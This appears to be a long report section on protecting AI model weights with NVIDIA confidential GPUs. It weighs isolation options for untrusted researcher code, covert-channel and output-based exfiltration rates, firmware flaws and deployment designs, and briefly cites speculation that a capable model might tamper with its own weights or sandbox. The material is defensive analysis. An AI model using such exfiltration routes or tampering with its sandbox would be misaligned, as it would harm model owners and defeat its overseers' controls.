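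Placing customers on different memory controllers almost eliminates the leak between them. On the two-processor server, the victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not. Song and colleagues did not measure how much this separation would slow the customers' work or limit where the provider could place them. The defence depends on the operator, so it protects against another customer but not against the host.

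The owner can instead pad the victim's memory use so that different activities look alike. A constant 256 MiB of padding reduced the accuracy of an attacker who adapted to the defence from 96 percent to 47 percent, which is no better than guessing. The padding uses memory bandwidth, and the team does not claim that this overhead is low. It also warns that padding alone is not enough, because the amount of traffic can still leak information.

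Keeping the whole model in GPU memory is a better first step, since it avoids the steady traffic that the attack needs and usually makes the model faster. Serving several users at once should also make individual answers harder to separate. To protect prompts, the owner can stop the serving software from reusing one user's saved calculations for another, though it will then have to repeat some of them.

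Disabling performance counters makes slow programs harder to diagnose. It also removes a possible defence, because some systems cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues use the counters to detect side-channel attacks. Neither their attack nor Song and colleagues' attack needs the counters, and Song's team ran its tests with the counters unavailable to the attacker. NVIDIA's decision to disable them therefore doesn't protect against all timing attacks.

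## Can untrusted researcher code run beside the weights in one confidential VM?

Untrusted researcher code can't safely run beside the weights in one confidential VM if confidential mode is the only protection. Suppose an outside researcher wants to run code inside the 70-billion-parameter model's VM, while the model is working, to study how it handles questions about weapons. The developer doesn't want the weights to leave with the results. Confidential mode prevents the host from reading the weights, but the researcher's code often can read them because it runs in the same VM.

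### Two programs on the same side of the barrier

In the simplest setup, the researcher's script loads the model with PyTorch. Each weight matrix is then an ordinary variable in the script, and saving it to a file takes one line of code. Confidential mode doesn't prevent this, because the script runs inside the VM.

Moving the model into a separate program helps, but the two programs still share a Linux kernel, NVIDIA's driver and usually the GPU, so code that took over the kernel could get the weights. The researcher's program may not even need to take over the kernel. If all user programs in a VM share an encryption key, as NVIDIA's patent application allows, the researcher's program could hold the key that encrypted the weights on their way to the GPU.

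Google and several partners had to solve this problem when they tested a secret model with secret prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave, its term for the protected VM and GPU, shields its user from the cloud provider. A developer and an evaluator who share a VM need protection from each other, which the enclave does not provide.

Attestation does not provide this either, because it identifies the software that loaded, not what that software will do. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks outside its scope. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave running an SSH server, which an administrator could use to log in and change the code after the other party had checked it. A notebook that lets the researcher run new code after attestation would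 have the same weakness.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a very capable model tampered with its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That doesn't follow from their description of attestation, in which the system hashes each layer of software as it loads. A later change in memory would not alter those hashes, so other software would have to detect it.

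The owner therefore has to add some separation of their own. These are the main options:

| Separation | What the owner has to trust | What the researcher can still do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query interface | The program that answers queries | Send prompts and read whatever data the interface offers | A bug, or a type of query that reveals too much |
| Separate processes or containers | The Linux kernel, NVIDIA's driver and the GPU's isolation of programs | Run any code on data that the model's program hands over | One kernel or driver bug exposes weights and keys |
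| Separate VMs and GPUs | The CPU's isolation of VMs, and the interface between them | Run any code, even as administrator, on data from the model's VM | The model's VM sends too much, or someone breaks the CPU's isolation |
| MIG partitions | The GPU's partitioning | Run GPU code on part of a GPU | NVIDIA doesn't list it for confidential mode, and partitions share some hardware |
| Code review or static checking | The reviewer or the checking program | Anything approved, including direct work on the weights | Approved code hides weights in its results |
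| Memory-layout obfuscation | All the software that serves the model | Anything | Code inside that software sees the normal layout |
| Output review | The reviewer, and the absence of other exits | Anything with small results | Information hidden in plausible results |

### Answering questions instead of running code

With a query interface, the researcher's code stays outside the VM and the owner's program answers a fixed set of requests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a workflow in which researchers propose questions remotely through PySyft, an open-source Python library from the non-profit OpenMined. NVIDIA's reference architecture for models on customers' premises divides control similarly. The customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go, and the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code.

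A text-only interface is enough for most benchmarks, but not for some of the safety evaluations that Trask and colleagues list as needing direct access, such as reading a model's activations, steering the model by changing them, or checking the exact probability of each token.

The owner could offer most of these as extra types of request. One might return the activations of a chosen layer, and another might add the researcher's own numbers to them. Each new type adds code that could have a bug, and detailed answers make it easier to train an imitation of the model. A researcher who wants to try a new mathematical analysis of the weight matrices would still need to run code on them.

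### Separate processes or separate VMs?

Linux normally stops one user's program from reading another's memory, and the GPU gives each program its own address space. These barriers are good enough for many shared computers, but a single kernel bug could expose the weights, and a frontier model's weights are unusually valuable. GPU access increases the risk because it lets the researcher's code send commands to NVIDIA's driver and to SEC2, and attempt a Rowhammer attack like GPUThor.

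An owner who relies on separate processes should therefore keep the researcher's process off the GPU if possible. The model's program can copy selected activations into CPU memory for the researcher's code to analyse.

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the owner may have to do this anyway. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, this mode does not support CUDA's interprocess communication, the usual way for one program to share part of its GPU memory with another. The notes also list Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at the same time, as unsupported in confidential mode.

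Ordinary containers add little protection because they share a kernel. NVIDIA's confidential containers instead run each pod, a group of one or more containers, in its own VM. Containers in the same pod still share a VM, so the researcher's container should go in a different pod from the model's.

Separate VMs are a much stronger barrier. The researcher can have full administrator rights in one VM and no rights in the VM that holds the weights. The researcher is then an outsider to that second VM, which is the kind of attacker confidential computing is meant to stop. The two VMs can verify each other by attestation and then communicate through a narrow interface.

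This requires more hardware. The example model already occupies all eight H100s in its server, so a researcher who needs a GPU needs a second server. With a smaller model, both VMs could share one server, because a Hopper server can host several confidential VMs with one GPU each. For containers, NVIDIA's support list requires that one VM get every GPU, which would prevent this, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the same container architecture apply that rule only to VMs with several GPUs. The owner should find out which document is right before planning to put both VMs on one machine.

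### MIG and confidential mode

MIG looks like a cheaper solution, since it can split one GPU into as many as seven partitions. NVIDIA says on its MIG product page that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this while "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing".

Other evidence suggests that customers can't use MIG and confidential computing together. In the NVIDIA forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reported that MIG worked until they turned on confidential mode, then showed as unsupported. A reply confirmed that the combination "is not currently supported", despite the advertising.

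In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, someone suggested that the hardware might support the combination but had not tried it. NVIDIA's 2026 support list for containers covers the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, but only as whole GPUs.

The support list is more reliable than the product page because its entries are tested combinations of hardware and software. Until NVIDIA documents a working setup, MIG is not an option for confidential mode on any of these GPUs.

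Even if MIG were supported, it would be a weak barrier inside a single VM, because one kernel driver would manage all the partitions and an attacker who took over the kernel could reach every one. MIG would be more useful for giving different VMs parts of the same GPU, but covert channels like PAGE404's would be a concern.

### Checking the code before it runs

Code review is the only option in the table that controls what a program does with weights it is allowed to read. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, the developer and the evaluator each submit their code, and the enclave runs the code only after both approve it. Whoever rents the machine can turn it off but has no other special power.

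The scheme also lets either side redact parts of its code that it wants to keep secret. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, which includes basic tensor arithmetic but nothing that can use the network. The reasoning is that these operations are public and harmless, even if the way someone combines them is a trade secret.

This approach protects the evaluator's prompts better than the developer's weights. Blocking the network doesn't stop a program from returning the weights as its result. For example, a program can add zero to a weight matrix, which takes only basic arithmetic, and return the unchanged matrix. Trask and colleagues require the evaluator's list to exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but whether addition leaks anything depends on what the program adds and who receives the answer. The owner should therefore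 not let a researcher redact any code that both reads the weights and affects the output.

Static checking automates part of the review by examining a program without running it. Gu and colleagues cite Honeycomb, a 2023 system by Mai and colleagues that uses static analysis to validate GPU applications when they load. Such a check can be more reliable than a tired human reviewer when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a program could read memory outside its assigned area. It is much less useful when the researcher has a legitimate reason to read the weights. A program that computes a statistic from a weight matrix may access memory in the same way as one that copies the matrix, so the checker would need a rule about what the results may contain.

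Reviewers also have to check whatever the code imports, because a malicious Python package could do more damage than the researcher's hundred lines and is harder to read.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM is a program that makes stolen memory harder to interpret. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) observe in *CloakLM* that serving software stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone who captured the raw memory could use this regularity to work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical memory. It also shapes PCIe traffic to leave an attacker less bandwidth for copying data out.

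Jain and colleagues designed this for attackers outside the serving software, such as someone probing the GPU's memory chips. They trust the serving software and drivers, and they exclude attackers who can read the table that shows where the scattered pieces are. Their stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy".

CloakLM does almost nothing to stop the researcher's code from reading the weights. A script that uses the model through PyTorch can read them in their proper order, because the model couldn't run otherwise. CloakLM might slow down a separate program that can read raw GPU memory, but such a program may be able to read the table too. CloakLM makes more sense as an addition to confidential mode to protect against physical attacks on HBM.

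### How long would 140 GB take to leak?

Suppose the owner lets the researcher's code read the weights but cuts off its network access. The code could still send data to an accomplice outside through a covert channel. Those demonstrated so far, though not in confidential mode, carried 20 bits per second between separate GPUs and 15,500 between MIG partitions. At the slower rate, the whole model would take:

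140 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 ÷ 20 bits per second = 5.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,800 years

A thief could shorten this by first compressing the weights to 4 bits each, or 35 GB in all. The same calculation applies to the output that the owner approves, if the researcher's code can fill all of it with stolen data:

| Way out | All 140 GB | 35 GB copy | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits per second | 1,800 years | 440 years | 13 seconds |
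| 15,500 bits per second | 2.3 years | 7 months | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 KB of approved output a day | 380,000 years | 96,000 years | First day |
| 1 MB a day | 380 years | 96 years | First day |
| 100 MB a day | 3.8 years | 350 days | First day |
| 1 GB a day | 140 days | 35 days | First day |

The figure of 2.3 years is too low, because about 5 percent of the bits on that channel arrived wrong. Correcting random errors at that rate would use at least 29 percent of the capacity, which raises the time to about 3.2 years. But using several channels or several copies of the VM in parallel could shorten it. A limit on approved output also has to apply to all researchers combined, since ten researchers with 1 GB a day each could copy the model out in two weeks.

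A daily output limit of 1 MB would protect the full set of weights very well, and much research would still fit within it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on one layer's activations, needs 8,192 numbers for this model, or 16 KB at two bytes each. Benchmark scores take even less. Raw activations do not fit, because a single token produces about 1.3 MB of them. The researcher would have to analyse them inside the VM and take out only the conclusions.

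No practical output limit protects a key, because keys are so small. Even the 2,048 bytes of session keys that encrypted the model on its way to eight GPUs would take only 14 minutes to send at 20 bits per second. The accomplice receiving them could be an operator who had saved the matching ciphertext and could then decrypt the model.

The owner therefore has to keep keys away from the researcher's code. Before that code starts, the VM should erase the key for the weights file and any keys for the connection that delivered it. The GPU's session keys are harder to remove because the driver needs them while the model runs. NVIDIA supports replacing these keys on a single H100, so the owner could replace them there after loading the weights. That would help only if nobody can recalculate the old keys from the master secret still in the VM. Putting the researcher's code in a separate VM avoids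 the problem.

### Reading the results before they leave

A human reviewer would probably notice a gigabyte of random-looking numbers in a results file, but not a 32-byte key hidden in a table. A thousand benchmark scores, each rounded to a whole percent, could carry about 830 bytes, enough for 26 keys. A malicious program limited to yes-or-no answers would need 256 of them to send one key.

The owner can reduce this hidden capacity by fixing the output's format in advance and removing random choices from the calculation. The owner must also limit error messages, logs and variation in when the program finishes, because the code can influence all of them.

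Recalculating results can catch some cheating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a verification server that checks a sample of a model's outputs. The owner has to trust this server to run its code correctly, so the paper suggests keeping the code simple, running it on protected hardware, or having independent teams operate several servers.

This is a good defence against an inference server that replaces genuine answers with stolen data. It wouldn't detect approved research code that hides data on purpose, because running the same code again would produce the same hidden message. To detect that, someone would have to write an independent version of the analysis and compare the results.

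Output review can also conflict with the researcher's need for secrecy. An evaluator who wants to hide test prompts from the developer will usually want to hide the model's answers too, since the answers often reveal the prompts. The developer then can't inspect what leaves the VM and must rely on limits that both sides have built into the software.

### What ran where in the trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran in 2024 on a Microsoft Azure server with an H100 and AMD's SEV-SNP. The small open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test.

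The researcher wrote code against fake versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed the code. The real model and data went into the enclave, and the machine shut down after returning the results. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which the developer of an unreleased model would want to hide.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving files and computing took 71 seconds, and writing and approving the code took the rest. At that pace, revising the code 20 times in a day would take about nine hours, so researchers doing exploratory work would soon want looser rules.

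In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Google could not see the test prompts. The model ran on one H100 in Google Cloud with Intel TDX.

Two groups of evaluators took part. AVERI, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

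The trial combined several of the barriers in the table. The weights entered the VM over an encrypted connection. Inside, Google's own server program ran the model and accepted requests through a local socket, a connection between programs on one machine. PySyft managed approval of each side's code. The evaluators therefore worked mostly through a query interface, so the trial provides little evidence about researchers who need to run new code directly on the weights.

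Trask and colleagues' general design sends the evaluator only aggregate scores, but in this run AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see those answers. Google DeepMind therefore could not have checked them by hand for hidden weights.

The team also did not have time to rebuild Gemini from open-source components, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would remain uninspected. This put AVERI's prompts at more risk than Google's weights, because the uninspected code was Google's own. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the attestation, so the weights never had to be protected from an outside operator.

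Neither account reports a test of whether the safeguards would catch deliberately submitted malicious research code. That would test separation better than another successful benchmark run. More trials may follow, since NIST, the US standards agency, has agreed to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers' models and other organisations' data.

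## How much independent security analysis has there been?

Outsiders have published very little security analysis, given how much the weights can be worth. They have produced one detailed study of how confidential mode works on the H100 and one hands-on test of the mode's attestation. Nobody appears to have published a review of the GPU's firmware by people who were allowed to read it.

### One H100, studied from the outside

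The detailed study is by Gu and colleagues, who posted a first version in July 2025 and presented it in 2026 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. They tested two VMs, one with driver 550.54.15 and the other with 570.86.15. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but it didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they gave each VM a single H100.

The team inferred how the closed parts work from how those parts interact with the open-source driver and from CUDA's calls to other libraries. They then checked the results against NVIDIA's patents, which they found hard to interpret.

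This is good evidence about what a hostile host can see in shared memory and the GPU's registers, because the team examined both directly. It is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the GPU. For example, a signature check can look correct from the driver's side even if the firmware that performs it has a bug.

The study did not test several things that matter to the owner of the 140 GB model. The model has to run in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where the links are unencrypted and the owner must trust four switches. The owner may also choose an Intel host or a Blackwell GPU. The weights will travel through CUDA, which the team could only speculate about.

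The firmware has changed too. The team's H100 ran VBIOS version 96.00.61. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* from August 2025 set the minimum for an H100 at 96.00.D9, which is a later version because the numbers are hexadecimal. An owner who follows NVIDIA's instructions is therefore running firmware that the study did not cover.

### Papers about speed

Most other research on the mode is about making it faster. Gu and colleagues cite six such papers. The independent work on Blackwell, by Asad and Grunseid, measured performance and did not audit security.

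These papers still describe how the protection works, but their descriptions may be wrong. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. This conflicts with Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, in which the driver and GPU agree on keys during start-up and a verifier checks the GPU later. An owner who believed Asad and Grunseid's version might think the hardware enforces attestation, when the key broker has to enforce it.

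*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's documents don't support this, and the paper includes no B100 tests because no cloud provider offered the GPU in confidential mode at the time.

CENSUS and the TEE.fail team both tested GPU attestation in use, but neither examined the GPU's firmware.

### Certificates, audits and credits

The H100 has passed one formal evaluation. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces a Level 2 certificate, the second lowest of four levels, under FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian government standard for products that use encryption. Corsec helped NVIDIA get the certificate, so the announcement is not neutral, but government bodies run the validation programme. The certificate is useful evidence that the GPU's encryption follows the standard. But FIPS evaluators don't try to break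 the whole system, and the certificate doesn't show whether the host can get around the memory firewall.

A firmware audit would be more informative. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a scheme called SAFE in which approved security companies review a vendor's firmware and publish a short report. Microsoft wrote that AMD was among the first to prototype such a report, for its MI300X GPU. NVIDIA does not seem to have published one for the H100 or B200. Even if it did, owners would have to read the findings themselves, because SAFE reviews don't give a pass or fail result, according to NCC Group's *OCP SAFE how to*.

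The closest thing to public bug-bounty results is the page where NVIDIA thanks people who report flaws. It lists well over a hundred credited CVEs (public ID numbers for security flaws) from 2025 and 2026, but not the products they affect. NVIDIA credits none of the eight members of Gu's team for those years, which suggests that it did not give their findings CVE numbers.

NVIDIA also has its own team that attacks its products to find flaws. In January 2024, NVIDIA published a security bulletin, rated critical, for its DGX H100 and A100 servers. On its credits page, NVIDIA credits that team with finding two of the bulletin's 11 flaws. Such work makes the products safer, but outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

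### Twenty-one attacks on the CPU side

Researchers have studied the CPU's half of the system far more than the GPU's. Gu and colleagues cite 12 works on flaws in AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Two are reviews by Google and ten are academic attacks, seven on AMD and three on Intel. Most of the attacks use a hostile host, for example to send the VM malicious interrupts or run it one instruction at a time. Their list doesn't include TEE.fail, DDRop, TDXRay or eight other attacks on AMD, including Fabricked and Mior.

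| Kind of work | NVIDIA's GPU mode | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Published outside reviews | None known | 3, all by Google |
| Detailed studies that did not lead to a break | 2: Gu and colleagues on the mechanism, CENSUS on attestation | Not counted |
| Published attacks on the protection itself | None known | At least 21 |
| Published attacks that get around it | 1: TEE.fail | Not applicable |

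The comparison is a little unfair to the CPU makers. The 21 attacks range from full control of a VM to small leaks, and cover two companies' products over several processor generations. AMD described SEV-SNP in 2020, four years before NVIDIA released its mode for general use in 2024. The GPU column excludes attacks on ordinary GPUs, such as PAGE404 and GPUThor, because nobody has shown them working in confidential mode.

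Cost partly explains the gap in independent analysis. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and renting one doesn't help much. A researcher needs to control the whole server to test what a hostile operator could do, but a cloud customer controls only the VM.

Documentation also affects which systems researchers study, as the Fabricked team's choice of AMD over Intel showed. NVIDIA has published less than AMD or Intel about the processors that enforce confidential mode. Its firmware is also signed, so researchers can't load a modified version to see how it behaves.

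### What NVIDIA has had to patch

NVIDIA's security bulletins from 2025 and 2026 include flaws in components that the owner has to trust. In February 2025, NVIDIA patched two flaws in Hopper's eight-GPU servers, the kind that the 140 GB model needs. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* (2025) reports that the more severe one, rated 8.1 out of 10, involved the management controller. Confidential mode already treats that controller as hostile, so this flaw alone should not have exposed any weights.

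The other flaw, in the GPU's VBIOS, let an administrator cause a denial of service by writing to an unsupported register, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025). Denial of service doesn't expose weights, but Gu and colleagues' scan only read the registers, so it could not have found a dangerous write like this one.

Flaws in the kernel driver are more common. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) describes several that NVIDIA patched in January. NVIDIA patched 15 more in May. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists the most serious as a use-after-free bug in the Linux driver, rated 8.8, in which the driver keeps using memory it has already freed. An attacker might use the bug to gain higher privileges. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the 580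 and 595 driver series among those affected, and NVIDIA's customers use both for confidential mode.

These bugs mainly help someone who can already run code inside the VM, such as an outside researcher. GPUBreach, one of the Rowhammer attacks, also depended on a previously unknown driver flaw, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga.

Another of the May bugs involves a race condition when the driver accesses sensitive memory. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026), the attacker must already be a privileged user. Inside the VM, such a user can read the weights without exploiting the bug.

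Servers cut off from the internet still need these patches. In the forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a user asked NVIDIA whether a bank's isolated servers needed the May update, since the attack requires local access. A compromised software package would have that access as soon as someone installed it.

Blackwell hardware has appeared less often. Vulners' *PT-2026-27503* describes a flaw in a microcontroller on the B300 that could allow denial of service and data tampering, but does not indicate that it exposes GPU memory. None of these bulletins reports a flaw in GPU attestation, the memory firewall or the encrypted transfers. This is mildly reassuring, although NVIDIA decides what goes into its bulletins.

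### A mining card with an A100 inside

People who wanted cheap computing power have exposed more about NVIDIA's firmware than any audit has. In 2021, NVIDIA sold the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has the same chip as the A100, an Ampere data-centre GPU, but NVIDIA restricted its speed and memory. When Ethereum stopped needing miners, the price of used cards fell to $400 or $500. In 2026, researchers described three ways to remove the restrictions.

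Jon Pry of Arizona State University published the first in June. The attack needs only software, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). An NVIDIA-signed loader copied data from the host without checking that it would fit, and Pry used this flaw to take over the most privileged mode of the chip's security processor.

Krohn explained another exploit in September at a hacker conference in Germany (*FACEB13D exploit*, 2026). NVIDIA had shipped a test version of its firmware alongside the production version and encrypted the test version with a key that was easy to guess. The team decrypted the code and found an overflow bug in it.

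In November a researcher called Kate briefly lowered the chip's voltage as it started, which made it misread the settings protecting its fuses. Finding the right moment to drop the voltage takes one to 48 hours per card and requires physical access, according to *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026). Kate told NVIDIA before publishing. The claim that an unlocked card outperforms an A100 is shaky (Amir, 2026, *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*), but it has no bearing on security.

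All three are relevant to how much trust the H100's firmware deserves. Pry's attack used a genuine loader with a valid signature. If Hopper had a similar bug, attestation might not reveal an attack, because the loader's hash would still match NVIDIA's reference value. Krohn's shows that encrypting firmware can hide a bug for years without making the code safer. Kate's is a fault injection attack, and nobody has publicly tested Hopper's countermeasures against fault injection.

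None of these attacks worked on an H100, let alone one in confidential mode. The mining card's security processors are an older type called Falcon, while Gu and colleagues describe Hopper's as RISC-V designs. Hopper also starts its firmware through a different processor, so the faulty loader probably has no role there. The old and new designs may still overlap, however. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, newer NVIDIA chips may include a core that runs both RISC-V and Falcon code.

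King of Computer Media suggests that a hostile host could use such a bug to break confidential computing. The worry is reasonable, but no one has demonstrated such an attack on Hopper.

Other NVIDIA products have had similar security problems. hexkyz (2021) described how hackers had extracted and analysed the firmware of a Falcon processor in the Nintendo Switch. A 2026 talk listed by SecWest demonstrated how to bypass secure boot on the BlueField-3, NVIDIA's processor for data-centre networking.

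### Is the design sound, or have few people looked?

There are good reasons to think the GPU's protection is sounder than the CPU's. A CPU has to protect a VM while running the attacker's code on the same chip, often on neighbouring cores. In confidential mode, the whole GPU belongs to one VM, and the host has only a few ways to reach it. Gu and colleagues, who controlled the host, examined several of them and found nothing worse than exposed metadata and some possible interference with commands.

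But a single study can't change the odds very much. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the GPU has a serious flaw a host could exploit, and that a study like this one would find such a flaw one time in five. After the study finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is still:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

After ten independent studies of the same quality, it would be about 10 percent. The one-in-five figure is a guess and should probably be lower for flaws in the firmware, which the team couldn't read.

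Lack of attention therefore better explains the lack of published breaks. The mining card supports this, because people found three ways in within six months once the hardware was cheap and the reward was obvious. An owner can reasonably rely on the mode to stop an ordinary dishonest administrator. There isn't enough evidence to rely on it against a government that can buy its own H100s and spend years analyzing the firmware without publishing anything.

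### Bug hunting with AI

AI agents could make this kind of research much cheaper. *Mjolnir* (November 2026) describes agents that searched for flaws in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware at start-up. Their findings included five flaws with CVE numbers and 22 other security bugs that Caliptra's developers fixed. One of the five let an attacker bypass secure boot by changing firmware after it was checked but before it was used, a danger that the H100's boot process shares. Another bug could let someone unlock debugging on a finished chip if the fuses meant to hold a key's hash were blank.

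The agents could read Caliptra's code because its developers publish it. NVIDIA's kernel driver is also open, so anyone can search it the same way. NVIDIA has already credited an automated tool, Tencent's Atuin engine, with helping to find one flaw from 2025, though it didn't name the product in the credit.

There is no public sign that AI agents have examined the H100's closed firmware. Outsiders would have to extract and decrypt it first, as Krohn's team did with the test version of the older code. NVIDIA already has the source code, so it could have AI agents examine it and then let an outside reviewer publish the results.

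## What do organisations add when they rely on it for weights?

An H200 in confidential mode blocks the same software attacks wherever it is, but it protects weights much better in a guarded data centre than in a customer's server room. Intel and AMD don't promise to protect their memory against interposers, so the security of the weights also depends on who has physical access to the machine. After researchers published two interposer attacks, Intel (2025) wrote that customers should "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

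Published designs cover a wide range of hosts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could run a model on machines it doesn't trust. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a version for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage clusters of servers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announces that it is extending the service behind its AI features to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Google also offers Gemini on servers that customers buy and maintain, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Manifold Labs is the most extreme case because its machines belong to anonymous providers.

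| Design | Who holds the hardware | Who controls access to the weights | What attestation covers | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | A cloud or on-premises provider | The model's owner | The software that handles the weights | Links between GPUs and backup copies are out of scope |
| C8s | A data centre or cloud | A key service that also has to pass attestation | VMs, GPUs and approved containers | Side channels, software bugs and physical attacks |
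| Apple | Google | Apple approves the software | Everything from firmware to applications | The full protections were due to arrive gradually over summer 2026 |
| Gemini on customers' premises | The customer | Google | The confidential VMs | None in Google's technical description |
| Manifold Labs | Anonymous providers | Manifold Labs' key broker, for the VM's disk | The CPU before the disk unlocks, the GPUs afterwards | Nobody has verified the providers |

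### The developer's own data centre

A developer that runs its own data centre chooses the guards and technicians, so it can do the most to guard against interposers. Confidential mode then mainly protects the weights from hackers and dishonest administrators who control the host. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt the technology. But Anthropic says in the announcement that it is "researching and building" the technology, which isn't evidence that Claude's weights already have this protection.

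The developer's own control over its keys can be a weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's administrator account with its cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy and decrypts the weights, without attacking any hardware.

If the developer trained the model outside a TEE, unencrypted copies of the weights exist elsewhere, which is another weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready. They also raise the possibility of training the most dangerous models inside a TEE, so that even the developer has no direct access to the weights. That would make ordinary research on those models much harder.

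### A large cloud

In a cloud, the provider's technicians can open the machine, and the developer has no say in who they are. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that C8s therefore requires a compromise. The owner trusts the cloud company not to probe the memory or swap memory modules, but doesn't trust its hypervisor or administrators.

This is reasonable because a remote intruder can take over a hypervisor but can't attach hardware to a server. It doesn't help if the company itself wants the weights, or if a government orders the company to hand them over.

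The cloud provider's software is also a concern. On Azure, for example, Microsoft runs a small hypervisor inside the customer's VM. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that a customer who wants protection from the provider needs either VM code that outsiders can inspect or its own virtualisation software. Hazy Research then assumes that one of these is in place.

Apple has added more safeguards than most customers could. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for the service. Apple says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the VM, including side-channel attacks. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the hardware in the service and holds attested keys in a separate confidential VM that takes no outside input.

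Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors where a compromised component could leak users' data. An attacker who stole an Intel attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, would still have to get past the other vendor's check.

Apple designed all this to protect users' data, but most of it should help protect weights too. A smaller developer can rent confidential GPUs but probably can't get Google to build a host stack for it. Its choice of hardware is growing, though. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of confidential VMs on Google Cloud with the RTX PRO 6000, and called it the first cloud offering of confidential Blackwell GPUs.

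### A customer's premises

For its on-premises Gemini service, Google Cloud requires a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight H200s. The customer buys the server and gives Google the service tag, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The confidential VMs shut down if the server loses contact with Google's attestation service for more than 30 minutes.

The shutdown stops a customer from taking the server offline and studying the running model for as long as they like. It wouldn't stop someone who already had access to the plaintext weights, since they could copy a 140 GB model out through one of the server's 100-gigabit ports in about 11 seconds. An attacker with an interposer could also avoid triggering the shutdown by keeping the server online.

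The customer would be well placed to use an interposer. The required processor, the Xeon Platinum 8592+, is a 5th-generation Xeon, a generation Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. Registering the server could help Google reject forged evidence from other machines, but the customer owns the registered machine. If the model spans several GPUs, data also crosses Hopper's NVLink in plaintext.

Intel says that an integrity mode available on these processors can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. The mode wouldn't stop an interposer that only records traffic. Google's technical description doesn't mention this mode, physical attacks or GPU attestation. However, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises platform supports confidential computing on GPUs as well as CPUs.

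Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no outside connection and so can't check in with Google every half hour. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Dave Driggers, chief executive of the reseller Cirrascale, says the weights are still protected because the model disappears when the power goes off, and tampering disables the machine until it goes back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

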